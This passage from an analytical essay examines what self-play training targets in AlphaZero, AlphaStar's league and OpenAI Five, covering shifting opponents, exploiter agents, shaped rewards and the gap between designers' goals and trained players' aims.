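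This reply is persuasive for OpenAI, where the record links specific defeats to specific changes. It also means the account describes the training only indirectly. Two teams with the same goal could train in very different ways, and one might prepare its program for human opponents much better than the other.

### A sequence of local targets

The disc game suggests a more sceptical answer, that such training has no single target. The learner improves against its current opponents, so its objective changes when they do. Balduzzi and colleagues themselves say that self-play involves setting and mastering a sequence of objectives instead of optimising one specified beforehand.

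The training target also shifted in AlphaStar's league, which gained a new player about every 70 minutes on average. Each new player slightly changed what the main agents had to do. The changes went further in the first league. At each round, DeepMind could adapt both the choice of opponents and the settings that determined an agent's learning objective (DeepMind, 2019).

Ordinary machine learning also changes its objective at every step, but it still has an overall target. A program learning to recognise photographs adjusts itself to reduce its errors on a different batch of images each time. Those batches come from one fixed collection, so over time the steps add up to fewer errors on the whole collection. In self-play, the learner's own changes determine what it trains against next, so the steps can lead it back to earlier strategies.

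Whether local targets add up to steady progress depends on the run. In AlphaStar they did. Its agents got better against people and against validation agents they had never trained with, and old players lost their weight in the league's Nash equilibrium, so the agents were improving at more than beating the latest opponent. The disc game can fairly be described as having only local targets, but for AlphaStar that description leaves out the overall progress.

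But the procedure did not guarantee this direction, and OpenAI found that a run could easily lose it. When OpenAI retrained its program from scratch as Rerun, the agents could buy Divine Rapier, an item that drops when its owner dies and that either team can then pick up. As the agents began to use it, their rating against reference opponents fell. When OpenAI repeated the experiment without the item, the rating kept improving.

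Berner and colleagues suspect that the original run avoided this problem because OpenAI added the item only after setting each team to share its rewards completely. With less sharing, such a valuable item changing hands might have made rewards too erratic to learn from. If they are right, the same game and kind of reward can make a learner better or worse depending on the order in which training introduces changes, so an account of the target that covers only the reward and the opponents is incomplete.

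### A different target for each member

Perhaps each type of agent in AlphaStar's league had its own target, and none had the target of the league as a whole. This explanation wouldn't make sense for a single learner. DeepMind describes the league similarly, saying that "playing to win is insufficient" and that the league also needs agents that expose the main agents' flaws.

The exploiters also played to win, so that slogan is a little misleading. According to Vinyals and colleagues, the three types of agent differed only in whom they played, when the system saved a copy of them, and how likely they were to restart, except that the main agents also got rewards for following human plans. A main exploiter received +1 for beating a main agent, and its reward did not depend on whether the main agent improved as a result. No agent was rewarded for the league's relative population performance,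 the figure DeepMind used to compare whole leagues.

One could object that the whole league had a single target, the robustness of the main agents. On this view, each exploiter may have had a narrow goal of its own, but the exploiters served only to train the main agents. This reading seems natural, since DeepMind left the exploiters out when it entered AlphaStar on Battle.net.

This is surely what DeepMind wanted, but as a description of the training it overstates the role of the main agents' objective. Tencent's TStarBot-X team copied the league with much less computing power and gave its main agent the same kind of objective as DeepMind's, but the exploiters couldn't keep up, and the main agent settled on one early attack. A main agent's robustness depended on how well other networks performed at other tasks, and no network's reward measured robustness against opponents outside the league.

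Dividing the target this way describes AlphaStar's procedure more accurately than the other accounts do, but it explains little about AlphaZero or OpenAI Five, which had only one learner each. It also leaves out the combined effect of the jobs on the main agents. The evidence supports only a modest answer, that the league pushed them towards being hard to beat for opponents that start from human play and train for a day or two.

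### Designers, procedures and players

These accounts conflict partly because "the target of the training" can mean what the designers wanted, what the training procedure pushes a network towards, or what the finished network aims at when it plays. Evidence about one is often not evidence about the others.

The OpenAI Five team wanted the program to win, but the training target also included rewards for gold, kills and damaged buildings. Some ways of adding rewards provably leave the best strategy unchanged. Berner and colleagues modelled their shaped reward loosely on these, but they acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't apply to it. In one small case, setting 128 leftover numbers to zero made the program win more games while its shaped reward stayed about the same. Berner and colleagues also think that the shaped reward probably influenced the program's style of play.

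The finished player's aim is harder to establish. Exploitability depends on all the opponents a player could face, but in a match the network faces only one, and the most it could sensibly attempt is to win that game. Training could therefore push strongly towards low exploitability and still produce a player that aims only at winning the current game, if it aims at anything.

The systems also differ in whether they use an explicit estimate of winning to choose their moves. AlphaZero does, because its search favours continuations that its network rates as likely to win. AlphaStar learned a similar estimate, but DeepMind needed it only for training, and in a match the network chooses actions without it. The network may still represent its chances of winning internally, but the design alone doesn't show whether it does.

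A test would need situations in which the possible aims call for different actions. For example, researchers could give OpenAI Five the chance to destroy the Ancient at once and see whether it delayed to collect more gold. Even then, a delay might come from caution or habit. Berner and colleagues report no such experiment. Balduzzi and colleagues avoid the question by adopting strict behaviourism, in which "an agent is what it does". Their mathematics uses only the results of games, so it can't support a claim about a player's aims.

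The fixes are evidence of what the procedures push agents towards, and they also show that the designers judged their agents by a standard that was not in the reward. In DeepMind's short experiments, the agent trained by self-play alone was almost the strongest of the four, but Vinyals and colleagues counted it as forgetful because some past version typically beat it in slightly more than half their games. Those games were not part of self-play training, so the losses did not reduce the agent's reward.

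Once DeepMind added past versions to the training, such defeats reduced the agent's reward. Adding exploiters meant that defeats by attacks no past main agent had used also reduced it. The reward still left out other parts of the standard. Games against the validation agents and against people on Battle.net never counted towards any agent's reward. DeepMind also neither trained the final agents against a person who could return with a new plan after each defeat nor measured how they would fare against one.
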